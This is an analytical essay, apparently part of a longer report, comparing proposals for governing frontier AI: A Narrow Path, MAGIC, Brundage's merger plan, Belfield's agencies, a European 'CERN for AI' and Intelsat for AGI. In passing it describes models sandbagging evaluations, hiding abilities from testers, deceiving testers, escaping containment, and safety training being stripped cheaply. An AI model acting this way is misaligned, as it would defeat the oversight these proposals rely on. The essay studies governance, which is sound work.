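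This improves on MAGIC, which asked for flexible monitoring without naming a measure, but it is vulnerable to "sandbagging", when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* (Giftson, 2025), an entry in a policy sprint where participants looked for flaws in the plan, points out this problem. A model just over the line would have the strongest reason to underperform, as would a developer that wanted to keep its licence.

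The plan would also cap each data centre's total computing power, whatever the owner used it for. Miotti borrows the idea of "breakout time" from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forbidden model takes 10^27 FLOP to train and each site is limited to 10^19 FLOP per second. Training it at one site would take at least 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years. Inspectors would have that long to detect the training, unless the owner shortened it by smuggling in more chips.

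In the same example, better algorithms that cut the necessary computation by a factor of ten would reduce the breakout time from three years to less than four months. One commenter considered this the primary weakness of *A Narrow Path*, because regulating and monitoring large data centres does little to stop algorithms from improving. The interviewer, Gus Docker, objected that a cheat could also spread one training run over a hundred sites, which would cut the three years to 12 days. Miotti replied that slow connections between sites make such training inefficient, and that countries would have to watch for it and punish it with sanctions. He also hoped for chips that can report whether a training run has a valid licence, but these were still prototypes.

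Docker also suggested to Miotti that a worldwide system of control might be authoritarian. Miotti admitted there was a trade-off, but replied that nobody is free to build a nuclear weapon in the backyard either. He added that holding back now would protect privacy later. A few large data centres are easy to inspect, but once dangerous models had spread to ordinary computers, governments could contain them only by watching far more people. For the same reason, he opposes releasing the weights of sufficiently powerful models.

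### The Commission and GUARD

Miotti models the Commission on the IAEA. It would track computing power, make sure each country had a licensing system, verify that countries were enforcing the safety conditions, and let them check one another.

GUARD would be the only place for research more advanced than private companies could legally do. Miotti proposes it to give countries a share in the benefits of AI and an alternative to national projects that might develop superintelligence by accident or on purpose. GUARD would aim for transformative AI. Miotti envisions this as a more powerful AlphaFold covering most of chemistry and biology, a tool rather than an agent acting on its own.

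A Narrow Path differs from the MAGIC proposal in two ways. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted a single institution to do all advanced AI development, whereas A Narrow Path would let licensed companies keep working below the limits. MAGIC could also have developed ever more capable systems as long as it could prove each one safe, while GUARD would have to stay short of superintelligence. To raise that ceiling, scientists would first have to learn to measure intelligence well enough to say where the danger begins. Developers would then keep a safety margin below that point.

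GUARD would have the security of a national-security facility. Results that researchers had "proven safe" would go to the signatory countries. Some of these results would remain dangerous in the wrong hands even if the AI was under control, since a system that can design medicines may also be able to design pathogens. GUARD could send those only to the governments of participating countries.

In his answers to questions from a webinar on the plan, Wood was sceptical of relying on secure sites, because supposedly secure biological laboratories have a long history of leaks and a powerful enough AI might escape by physical or psychological means. He would rather forbid some experiments until they were clearly safe. GUARD's ceiling does this for superintelligence, but its researchers would still be working closer to that limit than anyone else.

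One forum commenter suggested that GUARD could sell shares and subscriptions, which might gain the industry's support and make the laboratory more productive. Selling them would also bring back the commercial pressure that a public laboratory is supposed to remove, because investors would lose money whenever GUARD held back a product for safety reasons.

### Does the Commission supply the missing judge?

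No one was clearly responsible for judging whether MAGIC's systems were safe. Separating the rule-maker from the laboratory removes the worst conflict of interest in the 2023 treaty, because the body enforcing the ban would no longer be the one planning to build what the ban forbids. But the Commission would oversee GUARD independently only if it could refuse an experiment or a release there, and if GUARD's managers had no say in choosing the Commission's members.

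Most of the duties Miotti describes in the Future of Life Institute interview apply to countries. He says explicitly that outsiders should decide whether a company's model has broken out. He promises very strong monitoring and safety protocols for GUARD, but when he explains the release rule, he doesn't say which body would accept the proof of safety. The obvious answer would be to put GUARD under the same inspectors as the companies, with the power to close it.

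ControlAI has proposed a clearer shutdown power for national regulators. In its brief for domestic laws, a regulator's AI Safety Board, advised by a scientific group, sets the thresholds for licences and can order the shutdown of models or applications. A country could apply these powers to its own companies but might not be able to apply them to GUARD, because international organisations usually have legal immunity from the regulators of their host country.

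A commenter on the forum worried that a computing provider or developer would hesitate to use the plan's kill switch because of the cost, and suggested giving it to the regulator, which companies could sue for needless shutdowns. The commenter then decided that the authors probably intended something similar once the necessary chips were available, with companies handling shutdowns until then. GUARD's managers would have the same reason to hesitate, since they would be stopping their own research.

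The plan's safety criteria for companies are better defined than MAGIC's. An inspector can check whether a model left its virtual machine, or whether it outperformed remote workers, without deciding what "provably safe" means. Giftson nevertheless found several of the plan's definitions vague and its policies on AI capabilities technically unsound. The standard for GUARD is still that results must be "proven safe", which Miotti explains mostly by analogy with nuclear plants and bridges, where engineers already understand the physics.

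### Would enough countries join?

Miotti argues to the great powers that the alternative to cooperation is one country forcing the others to stop, which could lead to nuclear war. He cites the bans on biological weapons and human cloning as evidence that countries can give up a valuable technology. The biological weapons ban is a mixed precedent, because the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but ran a large secret weapons programme anyway, and the treaty had no inspectors to find it. The Commission would have inspectors, but they would need access to the places governments most want to keep private.

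China is the hardest case. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, also from the policy sprint, argues that any such treaty depends on a deal with China and that the one in *A Narrow Path* makes unrealistic assumptions about how one-party states work. This matters particularly for Phase 0, where the plan relies on national regulators to license developers. A regulator in a one-party state may have little power to refuse a project that the party's leaders want.

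Smaller countries have a different worry. Docker asked why Nigeria, for example, should sign if it might grow faster outside the treaty, and whether it would receive what GUARD produced. Miotti answered that every country faces the same risk of extinction, and that members would share the benefits. But the most powerful results would also be the easiest to misuse, so GUARD would have the most reason to hold them back.

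Giftson also thought that states needed more incentives to sign, that the licensing system was inequitable, and that the plan was unprepared for rare, extreme events. He recommended oversight that begins with chip manufacturing, and a moratorium on general-purpose AI until the tools for analysing it catch up. He concluded that even these changes would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

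The order of the phases makes the incentive problem worse. *A Narrow Path* places GUARD in Phase 1 but calls for countries to pass the Phase 0 laws immediately, so the first countries to legislate would be restricting their own developers before GUARD had anything to share. ControlAI has since kept to that order in its campaign, which its *Designing the DIP* describes as applying the principles of *A Narrow Path*. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* asks individual countries to legislate first and build pressure for a treaty afterwards.

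## Merging the leading developers: the plans of Miles Brundage and Haydn Belfield

In a 2024 essay, Miles Brundage proposes merging the work of building the most capable AI systems. The companies that already build frontier AI and a growing group of countries would pool their work in one civilian project, possibly spread over several sites. The plan would ban nothing at the outset. It goes further than the 2023 comparison of international bodies by Ho and colleagues, which Brundage co-wrote and which included a joint project for safety research.

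Brundage gives two practical reasons for a merger. The best security engineer or safety researcher now helps only one company, which may not be the one with the most advanced model. A merged project with a large lead could also take its time over safety, and small rivals would gain little by cutting corners, because they couldn't catch up even if they ignored safety completely.

### Security first, then safety, then capability

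The short version of the plan has four steps:

1. Design and build highly secure chips and data centres.
2. Speed up safety research, and agree on how to scale AI well beyond human intelligence while keeping it aligned.
3. Scale it.
4. Distribute the resulting intelligence around the world, largely through smaller models derived from the best ones.

Brundage also calls this the "5-4-5 Plan", because it aims first for level 5 security for model weights, then level 4 safety, then level 5 capabilities. Each is the top level of an existing scale. On the security scale, from the research organisation RAND, level 5 means withstanding the most capable state hackers. Security comes first because thieves could otherwise take whatever the merged project achieved.

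He writes that no AI data centre today is both large and secure. Some chips can protect a model while it runs, but the protected part is too small for a full-sized model, and no single company has enough bargaining power with chipmakers to change that. Governments would therefore have to push for better chips. An agency such as America's National Security Agency might then regularly attack the project's defences to find weaknesses. The step would succeed once nobody could remove the weights without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people. This test is demanding because it covers the project's own leaders as well as outside thieves.

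In the second step, companies would try to break one another's models, which they now rarely do before release. They would use AI systems for safety research under human supervision. They would also reconcile their frontier safety frameworks into a joint one and adopt a plan for a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Only in the third step would they combine computing power, engineers and secret methods to advance capabilities, with rigorous tests at set milestones. Brundage expects the resulting system to outperform any human organisation at any well-specified task on a computer. That would make it a superintelligence, although he avoids even the term AGI because he thinks it implies too sharp a divide between before and after.

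The order of the steps is the closest the essay comes to a firm rule, but Brundage would let them overlap, and the companies would keep improving their models during the first two. He sets no test for when safety research has advanced far enough for the third step to begin, and leaves that to the joint framework. He even thinks that a "relatively reckless" third step might be safer than letting the present competition continue. The essay lists possible investments in safety research but includes no dedicated division or guaranteed share of the budget.

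### Who would join, and what they would get

Brundage wants the United States to lead from the beginning. The other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) would help with security, and Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would join early because they are essential to making chips. He also wants some form of partnership with the European Union, and eventually with every country. He thinks the question of China has to be addressed soon, and that the United States and China might both take part if the security work went well and was done openly.

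Members could commit their resources in stages. One company might contribute 1 per cent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its contribution to 3 per cent. Members could also sign contracts that take effect only when enough others have signed.

Brundage gives reasons why the companies might join but proposes no compensation scheme. They might avoid being nationalised or regulated out of existence, sell chips and energy to the project, or gain prestige, and some might join because they thought it right. The project could also spin off useful products along the way. He leaves open which technology would be free and which the companies could sell, explaining that he "ran out of steam after 10,000 words".

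The omission affects safety as well as money. Companies would have a reason to press for early releases if they earned more from each one. If they earned too little, a leading developer might stay out, and the project would lose the head start that is supposed to let it be careful.

### What outsiders could check

Outside researchers who want to study a model's internals mostly have to use open models that lag behind the frontier. Brundage would let them examine the most capable systems through specially designed connections or on visits to the site, without handing over the weights. He also wants strong protection for whistleblowers, so that staff would quickly expose any false claim by management about who had access to the AI or could change its goals. Every security or integrity failure would lead to an investigation, and leaders would lose their jobs if necessary. The essay doesn't say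 who would carry out the investigations or dismiss the leaders.

Brundage would keep the weights secret but disclose a good deal about the project. He argues that too much secrecy would deprive the designers of useful criticism and make other countries suspect a race. As a security measure, he suggests dividing up knowledge of the algorithms so that one leaker could reveal only part of it, but he concedes that too much division might make it impossible to earn outsiders' trust. In that case, the project might have to rely on its lead in computing power.

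He also wants experts, governments and the public to discuss how much risk is acceptable, such as whether to accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level of capability. Somebody would still have to turn that discussion into a limit and decide whether the project had met it. He offers only illustrative ideas for how to do this, such as requiring wider agreement for higher-stakes decisions. He worries that a member with a secret AI project could vote for delay to catch up, so some decisions might go to people chosen at random, who would have no stake in the outcome beyond humanity's welfare.

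If safety work fell behind the agreed limit, the project "could slow down for a bit" after or during the second step, or midway through the third. This is a hope rather than a pause condition, because nobody has a duty to stop and there is no rule for restarting. Brundage also accepts that rivals outside the project would limit how long it could wait. His plan has a better answer than MAGIC's for what staff would do during a long stop. They could work on beneficial uses of existing systems while confidence in the next ones grew.

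### The obstacles Brundage concedes

After his Berkeley lecture, a student asked Brundage why the idea was controversial. He blamed vested interests, then decided that this was the wrong answer. The bigger obstacle, he wrote, was that nobody had a detailed plan that dealt with feasibility and with the interests of companies and countries. He called this a low "policy readiness level" and offered the essay as a first attempt to raise it. On the other objections, he concedes a lot:

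- **Bureaucracy:** The project could become huge and ineffective. He would keep its scope narrow, leave work such as chip design to private firms, and plan in advance for winding it down.
- **Competition law:** Companies would probably need special permission from governments to cooperate this closely.
- **Military use:** He is unsure whether to exclude it and negotiate arms control separately, or to allow defensive work inside the project.
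- **Concentrated power:** A badly designed merger could make this danger worse. His answer is to put the technology in one project but spread control over it widely, as CERN does.
- **Rivals outside:** Members would watch for them using intelligence services, and would count on having more computing power and talent. But he can't rule out that some capabilities, such as designing biological weapons, are dangerous even in the hands of a project that is far behind.

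Brundage also accepts that the merger might fail as the Baruch Plan did. That American proposal of 1946 would have put nuclear technology under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it while building its own bomb. He argues that AI differs because it began in private companies rather than in armies, and because its supply chain is far more concentrated. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, is the only supplier of a machine essential for making the best chips. This concentration may not last, because he also expects China to become more competitive in chips within several years.

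Brundage has since worked on verification, which doesn't depend on a merger. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that Brundage had founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of the leading companies. In a paper on such audits with many co-authors, Brundage (2026) starts from the finding that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' safety and security claims are accurate. In *Some recent stuff I wrote*, Brundage also lists two papers he contributed to on verifying international AI agreements. If auditors learn to check competing companies, the same methods could later give the merged project the outside scrutiny that he mostly hopes for in his essay.

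### Belfield's two bodies

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who commented on a draft of Brundage's essay, had already proposed separating the organization that builds frontier models from the one that supervises it. Under his plan, which the Future of Life Institute funded in 2024, all frontier training would take place at a "CERN for AI". An International AI Agency would control chip imports and supervise the release of the models.

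Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, develops this into four institutions. The text was written in September 2024 and appeared online in July 2025. National regulators would oversee companies, and the agency would harmonise their standards, monitor compliance and eventually inspect data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement would provide enforcement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without international safeguards. Belfield thinks the threat of a chip ban would work because chips go out of date too fast for a country to get around it by stockpiling. A banned country could buy chips again once it complied.

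The fourth institution, a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading AI companies, replaces the "CERN for AI". It would absorb rival projects through the chip market instead of banning them. Manufacturers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps later to no one else. Private developers could join, train smaller models or build on the partnership's models.

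Belfield answers the question about money that Brundage left open. He argues that the companies should be able to profit from the partnership's AI, because buying them out would cost trillions and seizing them would provoke fierce legal and political opposition. Letting them profit makes their cooperation more likely, but it also brings back some of the commercial pressure that he says makes private projects less safe.

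### From a shared project to an American-led one

Belfield's paper grew out of *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which he co-wrote. That earlier paper described a project that might include rival powers. If any participating country had serious concerns about the safety or security of the next phase, the project could pause to address them. Countries could also withhold their next investment.

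By the time he wrote his own paper, Belfield thought the risk of espionage made a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. His model was now the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and its allies help fund. He expected the American government to make the decisions after informing or consulting its allies, because voting could lead to gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. An ally that thought a training run was dangerous could object or leave.

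The change weakens the safety provisions. A country that leaves takes its money with it, and the Netherlands or Taiwan could also withhold equipment or chips, but this would be a slow way to stop a training run under way. Belfield doubts that the East Asian allies could defy the United States, since they depend on it for their defence.

Belfield nevertheless ranks the allied partnership as safer than a private or purely national project, but less feasible than either. He argues that a clear lead would reduce the pressure to race, and that consulting allies would force officials to produce and discuss evidence. These arguments are reasonable, but the rankings are his own judgement, and he says that experts disagree on the question.

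Belfield defines a safe process as one that does not deploy advanced AI until rigorous tests have shown it to be safe and aligned. This definition sets a goal for the partnership without specifying who would enforce it. He writes that risk assessments and tests before, during and after training "could" make the partnership's pilot project a model of good practice. The paper does not propose a safety division inside the partnership or set aside money for alignment research, but Belfield expects government AI safety institutes outside the partnership to do more research of their own.

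### Inside or outside the project?

Most of Brundage's overseers would work inside the project. While the companies were still rivals, they would test one another's models and have a strong incentive to find faults. As the companies merged, their testers would become colleagues working on the same system. Visiting scientists would remain independent, but the essay gives them no power to stop a training run or a release.

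Belfield proposes an agency outside the partnership that "could oversee" it, the transfer of its models and the licensed organisations that receive them, watching for copying and for changes that make a model dangerous. The partnership's managers would find it harder to control an agency with its own inspectors than an internal overseer. But the agency's main sanction works best against countries that need to import chips. The partnership would have its computers in the United States and first claim on the newest chips, so to punish it, the United States and its allies would have to cut off their own project. These countries would probably also be the agency's members, since Belfield expects it to exclude China. The agency would have a mandate both to promote frontier AI and to make it safe.

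Belfield's rules for national regulators are stricter. A company planning a frontier training run might have to submit a safety case and, in time, get approval first. Regulators could also refuse permission to release a model. If the same rules covered the partnership, it would face a real check before training began, but an American regulator would be judging a project led by its own government. The advance checks would also apply only above a compute threshold, which was 10^26 FLOP when he wrote. Smaller training runs would need no advance notice, though their models would still undergo tests before release.

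One of Belfield's technical ideas could give the allies back their power to halt the project. Chips could block a frontier training run until every party had approved it with a cryptographic key, which he compares to distributing a veto. He suggests this mainly to make stolen or diverted chips useless, but the partnership could use it for its own training runs. However, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), proposals like Belfield's depend on enforcement built into chips and on ways of verifying training that do not yet exist at the standard governments would need.

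## The Centre for Future Generations' CERN for AI

The Centre for Future Generations wants European governments to build and run their own laboratory, whereas Belfield's partnership would leave the final decisions to Washington. Juijn and colleagues argued for the laboratory in September 2024. The Centre followed early in 2025 with an institutional blueprint, on which Belfield and Brundage gave feedback.

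The founding members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Countries that joined later could become full members, with votes and access to the most sensitive work, or partial members with neither. The centre thinks negotiating a treaty, as CERN's founders did, would take too long for AI, so it recommends a Joint Undertaking, an EU legal form for research partnerships between governments and companies. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, began operating ten months after it was proposed.

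The laboratory's mission would be "trustworthy general-purpose AI", a term the centre uses for any system that can handle many different tasks, including ChatGPT. The centre doesn't define AGI or set it as a goal, but it wants an institution that could one day extend the capabilities of the world's most advanced systems. At that point the laboratory would face the same control problems as an AGI project.

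### Thirty billion euros for neglected research

Juijn and colleagues put the cost at 30 to 35 billion euros over three years. Their detailed estimate is 31.5 billion, of which 24.5 billion would pay for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, the connections between them and the buildings to house them. Another 4.5 billion would pay 3,000 staff, and the rest would cover energy and running costs. In 2024 they thought this would make the laboratory's hardware competitive with that of the leading companies by 2026.

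The centre advises against trying to beat American companies at their own methods, even with that much hardware, because those companies have years of experience and unpublished techniques. The laboratory would instead run three to ten research programmes on approaches that companies neglect. One might combine neural networks with formal reasoning, and another might try to prove mathematically that a system stays within set limits. Companies mostly copy one another, so if their shared approach can't produce safe AI, they will probably all fail. The centre accepts that nine in ten programmes may miss their goals, provided the successes are large enough.

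This is a better reason for a public laboratory than catching up with Californian companies. But the laboratory could also train large models like those already on sale, to earn income and gain experience, and the blueprint requires it to improve Europe's competitiveness from its first day. Safety research and commercial work would therefore compete for the same chips and people.

### The missing science and the 25 per cent rule

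Between its two CERN reports, the centre published *We have no science of safe AI*, a report on why safety research needs more money. Janků, Reddel and colleagues examine the three safety techniques that leading companies use most and find that none can provide strong assurance. One of those colleagues, Jason Hausenloy, had also co-written the MAGIC proposal.

The first technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. This discourages harmful answers but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Anyone who has the weights can remove the restraint with further training, which in one case cost about $200. Companies also test models for dangerous capabilities, but testers can try only a fraction of what a model might do, and a sufficiently capable model may recognise the test and hide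 its abilities. Interpretability researchers examine the inside of the model, but a single artificial neuron may respond to unrelated things such as cats and cars, and researchers can identify a feature only after training has produced it.

Janků and colleagues also argue that the field spends far too little on safety. They compare an estimate that 2 per cent of published AI research is about safety with the roughly 90 per cent of research spending that drug companies devote to testing and quality assurance. The comparison is weak, because one figure counts papers and the other counts money. The Centre for Future Generations' later *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* compounds the problem by citing the same page for a claim that the AI industry invests only about 2 per cent of its research budget in safety. OpenAI's record is better evidence, because the company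 promised 20 per cent of its computing power to safety work and, according to Janků and colleagues, never delivered it.

The blueprint would reserve at least 25 per cent of the laboratory's resources, counting both computing power and spending on staff, for "foundational" programmes, because the centre expects that money would otherwise go to projects with quick results. Under the 2024 budget, this share would be about 50,000 superchips and 1.1 billion euros of staff costs over three years. Neither Brundage nor Belfield guarantees safety research any share of resources.

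The centre gives three examples of foundational work:

- interpretability, including ways to make a model's written reasoning reflect how it actually reached an answer
- "bounded and verifiable architectures", meaning designs with mathematical guarantees about what a system can output
- reliable reasoning, including fewer invented facts.

Work on reliable reasoning could undermine the 25 per cent rule, because a model that reasons better is also more capable. Janků and colleagues warn about this problem, which they call "safety washing". They cite a study in which about half of the usual safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the correlation was 81 per cent. The laboratory could spend its entire 25 per cent on reasoning and report better safety scores, yet learn little about control. Janků and colleagues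 would want publicly funded researchers to show that their work advances safety more than capabilities. The blueprint does not apply that test to the 25 per cent or make anyone responsible for checking the share.

The 25 per cent minimum for foundational research is also modest, since an equal split among the four focus areas (foundational research, scaling, applications and hardware) would give it the same share. Total safety spending could be higher, since the hardware programmes might include tamper-resistant chips that help verify how people use AI, and the scaling programmes would apply the foundational results to large models.

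### Two security tiers

Juijn and colleagues divide the laboratory's work into two tiers, using the RAND security scale that Brundage also uses. Most research would be done in a lower tier at levels 1 and 2, which are meant to stop amateurs and opportunistic professionals. The upper tier, at levels 3 and 4, would be for models that exceed internal risk thresholds and for sensitive defensive work such as automated cybersecurity.

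Under the blueprint, lower-tier programmes would usually be spread across universities and companies around Europe, while upper-tier programmes would almost always have in-house teams and very little outside collaboration. The laboratory's management would assign each programme to a tier after a three-month trial period.

Juijn and colleagues place interpretability research in the lower tier, where outsiders can take part. That would help the field grow, but models dangerous enough for the upper tier most need independent study, and few outsiders could access them.

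The upper tier may also be too weak. On RAND's scale, level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers, with budgets of around $10 million, while level 5 is for top-priority operations with budgets of around $1 billion. A state could easily decide that the results of a 30-billion-euro project were worth more than $10 million. Juijn and colleagues say that the upper tier may need level 5 later, as the models become more valuable. Brundage would want level 5 in place before the project pushed capabilities further.

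### Three ways to release a model

The blueprint has a separate scheme for distributing the largest models, which becomes stricter as they become more capable:

1. At first, the laboratory publishes its models openly, so that small firms can build on them.
2. When open release becomes too risky, for instance because a model could help with cyberattacks or synthetic biology, qualified firms receive the weights under a secure licence and help fund the research in return.
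3. When a model raises extreme security concerns, the laboratory keeps the weights and lets customers use the model only through its own servers.

The third stage offers the most control, because the laboratory can monitor use, block a customer or withdraw the model. In the second stage, it has to rely on every licensee's security and good faith. The open release in the first stage is irreversible. If researchers discover a dangerous ability six months later, moving to the second stage protects only the next model, and the $200 retraining that Janků and colleagues describe would work on the copies already in circulation.

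All three stages end with someone outside the laboratory using the model. None provides for the laboratory to keep a model entirely to itself or delete it. The scheme also earns more from models under stricter controls, since the centre expects that selling access to the most dangerous ones could bring in more than the research costs. Member governments could still refuse a release, but they would forgo income that the blueprint suggests sharing among them.

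### Who appoints, who audits and who decides

The centre wants politicians to decide strategy openly, since it expects them to influence a supposedly neutral board anyway. Management would handle daily work, and independent experts would advise the politicians.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it reviews | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member Representative Board | Each member state nominates one person, whom a supermajority must approve | Strategy and management's quarterly reports | Decides. It hires and can replace the Executive Director, and approves significant scaling and release decisions |
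| Mission Alignment Board | The Member Representative Board chooses the first members, who propose their own successors for its approval | Whether the laboratory keeps to its mission, with parts of the audits made public | Advises, and drafts the Responsible Governance Plan |
| Scaling and Deployment Board | The Member Representative Board | Whether the laboratory follows its Safety and Security Framework | Advises on scaling and release, and helps write the framework |
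| Executive Director | The Member Representative Board | The work of the other four directors | Decides. The director can overrule, appoint and dismiss those colleagues |

Votes on the Member Representative Board could depend partly on each country's investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The European Commission might have a seat to break ties.

Both expert boards count as independent oversight because management neither appoints nor directs them. MAGIC had no such body, and Brundage relied largely on people inside his project. The centre also protects the Mission Alignment Board's published findings from management's influence, so the public might learn of a problem even if the Executive Director wanted to keep it quiet.

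The Scaling and Deployment Board is in a more awkward position because it would help management write the safety framework, share responsibility with the Director of Security for following it day to day, and then audit whether the laboratory had followed it. If the framework had a serious gap, the board would have to criticise its own work.

The Executive Director would oversee directors of research, infrastructure, security and operations, but no director of safety. The blueprint allows for more directors later, and gives a Director of Product as an example. Security and safety overlap, but an expert in protecting data centres from theft may know little about whether a model is deceiving its testers. The Executive Director could also dismiss the Director of Security, who is supposed to help enforce the framework.

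In the 2024 report, Juijn and colleagues proposed something closer to a safety division, a unit called RAID (Risk Assessment, Information Sharing and Disclosure). It would have studied threats from the laboratory's own models and from elsewhere, reported them to governments, and taken charge of risks specific to AI, such as deceptive or autonomous behaviour. They wanted it to be independent of regulators so that companies would report incidents to it freely, but did not explain how it would be independent of the laboratory that housed it. The blueprint's description of the organisation omits RAID and does not assign its duties to anyone else.

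The Member Representative Board, the laboratory's top body, would have no formal external oversight. The centre relies instead on voters to hold their governments to account. This would be a slow way to correct a bad decision about a training run, particularly if the relevant facts are in the upper security tier. The laboratory would also have to follow EU law, so a regulator could examine some of its work, but the blueprint gives no outside body a say in the board's decisions.

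### If-then rules without a stop

Two documents would set if-then rules for how the laboratory responds as its models improve. The rules would be agreed in advance so that nobody has to write them during a crisis.

The Safety and Security Framework would cover the models. If a system passed a set level of skill in synthetic biology, for instance, the laboratory might have to monitor its use more closely and protect its weights better. Management and the Scaling and Deployment Board would draft the framework, building on those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the Member Representative Board would approve it.

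The Responsible Governance Plan would apply the same method to the institution itself. If the stakes of a release grew large enough, an additional body might have to review it. If models became extremely dangerous in the wrong hands, staff might need security clearances and the work might move to fewer sites. The centre argues that the laboratory could then begin with little bureaucracy and add checks when they are worth the delay. This is a sensible answer to the complaint that public institutions are slow, provided the thresholds are set early and in the right places, but the blueprint leaves them to be negotiated.

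It also contradicts itself about who approves the plan. One passage requires the consent of both the Member Representative Board and the Executive Director, while a later one mentions only the board. Under the first version, the Executive Director could veto new limits on their own power.

The blueprint never requires training to stop. Its thresholds lead to better monitoring, tighter security, narrower release or more oversight, and the laboratory could comply with all of them while continuing to train the model. The framework's drafters might adopt a stopping rule from the company policies it builds on, but they don't have to. The blueprint does give hiding information without a clear security reason as a reason to end a research programme early, but this would not apply to a programme that openly reported a dangerous model.

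If the Scaling and Deployment Board found in an audit that a model in training was deliberately failing tests of its hacking ability, the board could recommend a halt. If the Executive Director disagreed, the matter would go to the Member Representative Board, which receives quarterly reports and stays out of daily operations. The member governments could replace the Executive Director, probably by a weighted supermajority, but the training run might finish before they voted.

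They would have more control before training began. Since the Member Representative Board approves significant scaling decisions, it could refuse to let the laboratory start a much larger run. If that approval counted as a major decision, a minority of cautious states could block it. However, the blueprint specifies no finding that would oblige the board to refuse and no test for lifting a refusal. MAGIC had the opposite problem, with a rule for stopping but nobody to apply it.

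Janků and colleagues had already suggested options for such a rule, including compulsory tests whenever training passes a compute threshold, even if this means pausing the run. If the tests reveal a dangerous capability, the developer might have to stop immediately or wait for government approval. They also recommend the ability to shut systems down, and "red lines" against building systems that can replicate and improve themselves. The blueprint cites their report but adopts none of these options, even though two of its five authors, David Janků and Max Reddel, helped to draw them up.

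The omission is easier to defend for a laboratory that starts well behind the frontier, because its models would be unlikely to have capabilities that others lacked. But the centre wants the laboratory to reach the frontier eventually. By then the members would have spent tens of billions of euros and would want a return, so a stopping rule would be much easier to agree on at the founding.

### What the EU has built so far

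The centre left out some of the safety provisions as soon as it began to campaign. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, a 2024 opinion piece by Reddel and Pataki, lists the four most critical elements as scale, entrepreneurial leadership, security and benefit-sharing, but not independent oversight. In a 2025 submission, the centre proposed that RAISE, the Commission's planned institute for AI in science, should host the laboratory's research hub. It suggested that the institute "could initially invest a substantial amount" in trustworthiness and later move most of its work to applications. This replaced the 25 per cent minimum with an unspecified share that would shrink over time. For governance, the submission referred officials to the blueprint.

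The Commission introduced RAISE in a science strategy that accompanied its Apply AI Strategy of 8 October 2025. Lewis Silkin's *Apply AI* (2025) describes the Apply AI Strategy as a plan to spread AI through industry and the public sector. RAISE is a virtual institute, so it lacks the central site that the centre's in-house teams and upper security tier depend on.

The Commission's effort to build frontier models went into another programme, the Frontier AI Initiative. It was part of the Apply AI Strategy and was launched in November 2025 at a Berlin summit on digital sovereignty, according to the European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* gives the initiative's purpose as competitiveness, sovereignty and security. But BayFOR's *European Commission Seeks Experts for Frontier AI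 Forum* lists trustworthiness among the topics for the experts who met in April 2026 to advise on the initiative.

In February 2026 the European Commission opened a competition, announced in *Turning strategy into action* (2026), to fund a single project that would train a frontier model. The winner was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*, its model will have more than 400 billion parameters, work in all 24 official EU languages and be openly available. Meta's Llama 3.1 had already reached that size in 2024.

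EUROPA's model corresponds to the first stage of the centre's release scheme. But the centre would choose between open release, licences and its own servers according to how dangerous a model was, whereas the Commission has promised an open model without knowing what it will be able to do.

The Safety and Security Framework has survived better, because it never depended on the laboratory. The centre took the idea from the draft code of practice for the EU AI Act, and the final code of July 2025 kept it for developers of the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter for each word fragment in the data. If EUROPA's model uses all of its 400 billion parameters at every step, it will pass that threshold after about 4.2 trillion fragments, far fewer than Meta used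 for Llama 3.1. The consortium would then have to assess and reduce the risks as a regulated developer, but without the centre's expert boards or a minimum budget for safety research.

European leaders have meanwhile become more interested in restraining frontier AI companies. In September 2026, von der Leyen said she would invite the main laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to "pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). The same month, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). But the pressure to catch up has continued. On 30 November, an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to draw level with the United States and China (Euronews,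 *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026).

The closest thing to the centre's laboratory is now the European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture that several European countries have agreed to set up to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the lab will have initial funding of over 1 billion euros and is expected to open in the second quarter of 2027. That is about a thirtieth of the funding the centre asked for and too little to run its full research programme, but the lab could still reserve a quarter of its budget for foundational work and let independent experts audit its models.

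## Intelsat for AGI: safety decided by weighted votes

In Forethought's 2025 report on Intelsat, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar assume that no joint AGI project will happen unless it suits the United States. Early Intelsat left the United States in control but required some allied votes for important decisions, and they think an AGI project could do the same. They leave open who should join, how to divide the votes, how to hold members to their promises if one of them gained a decisive advantage, and how to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

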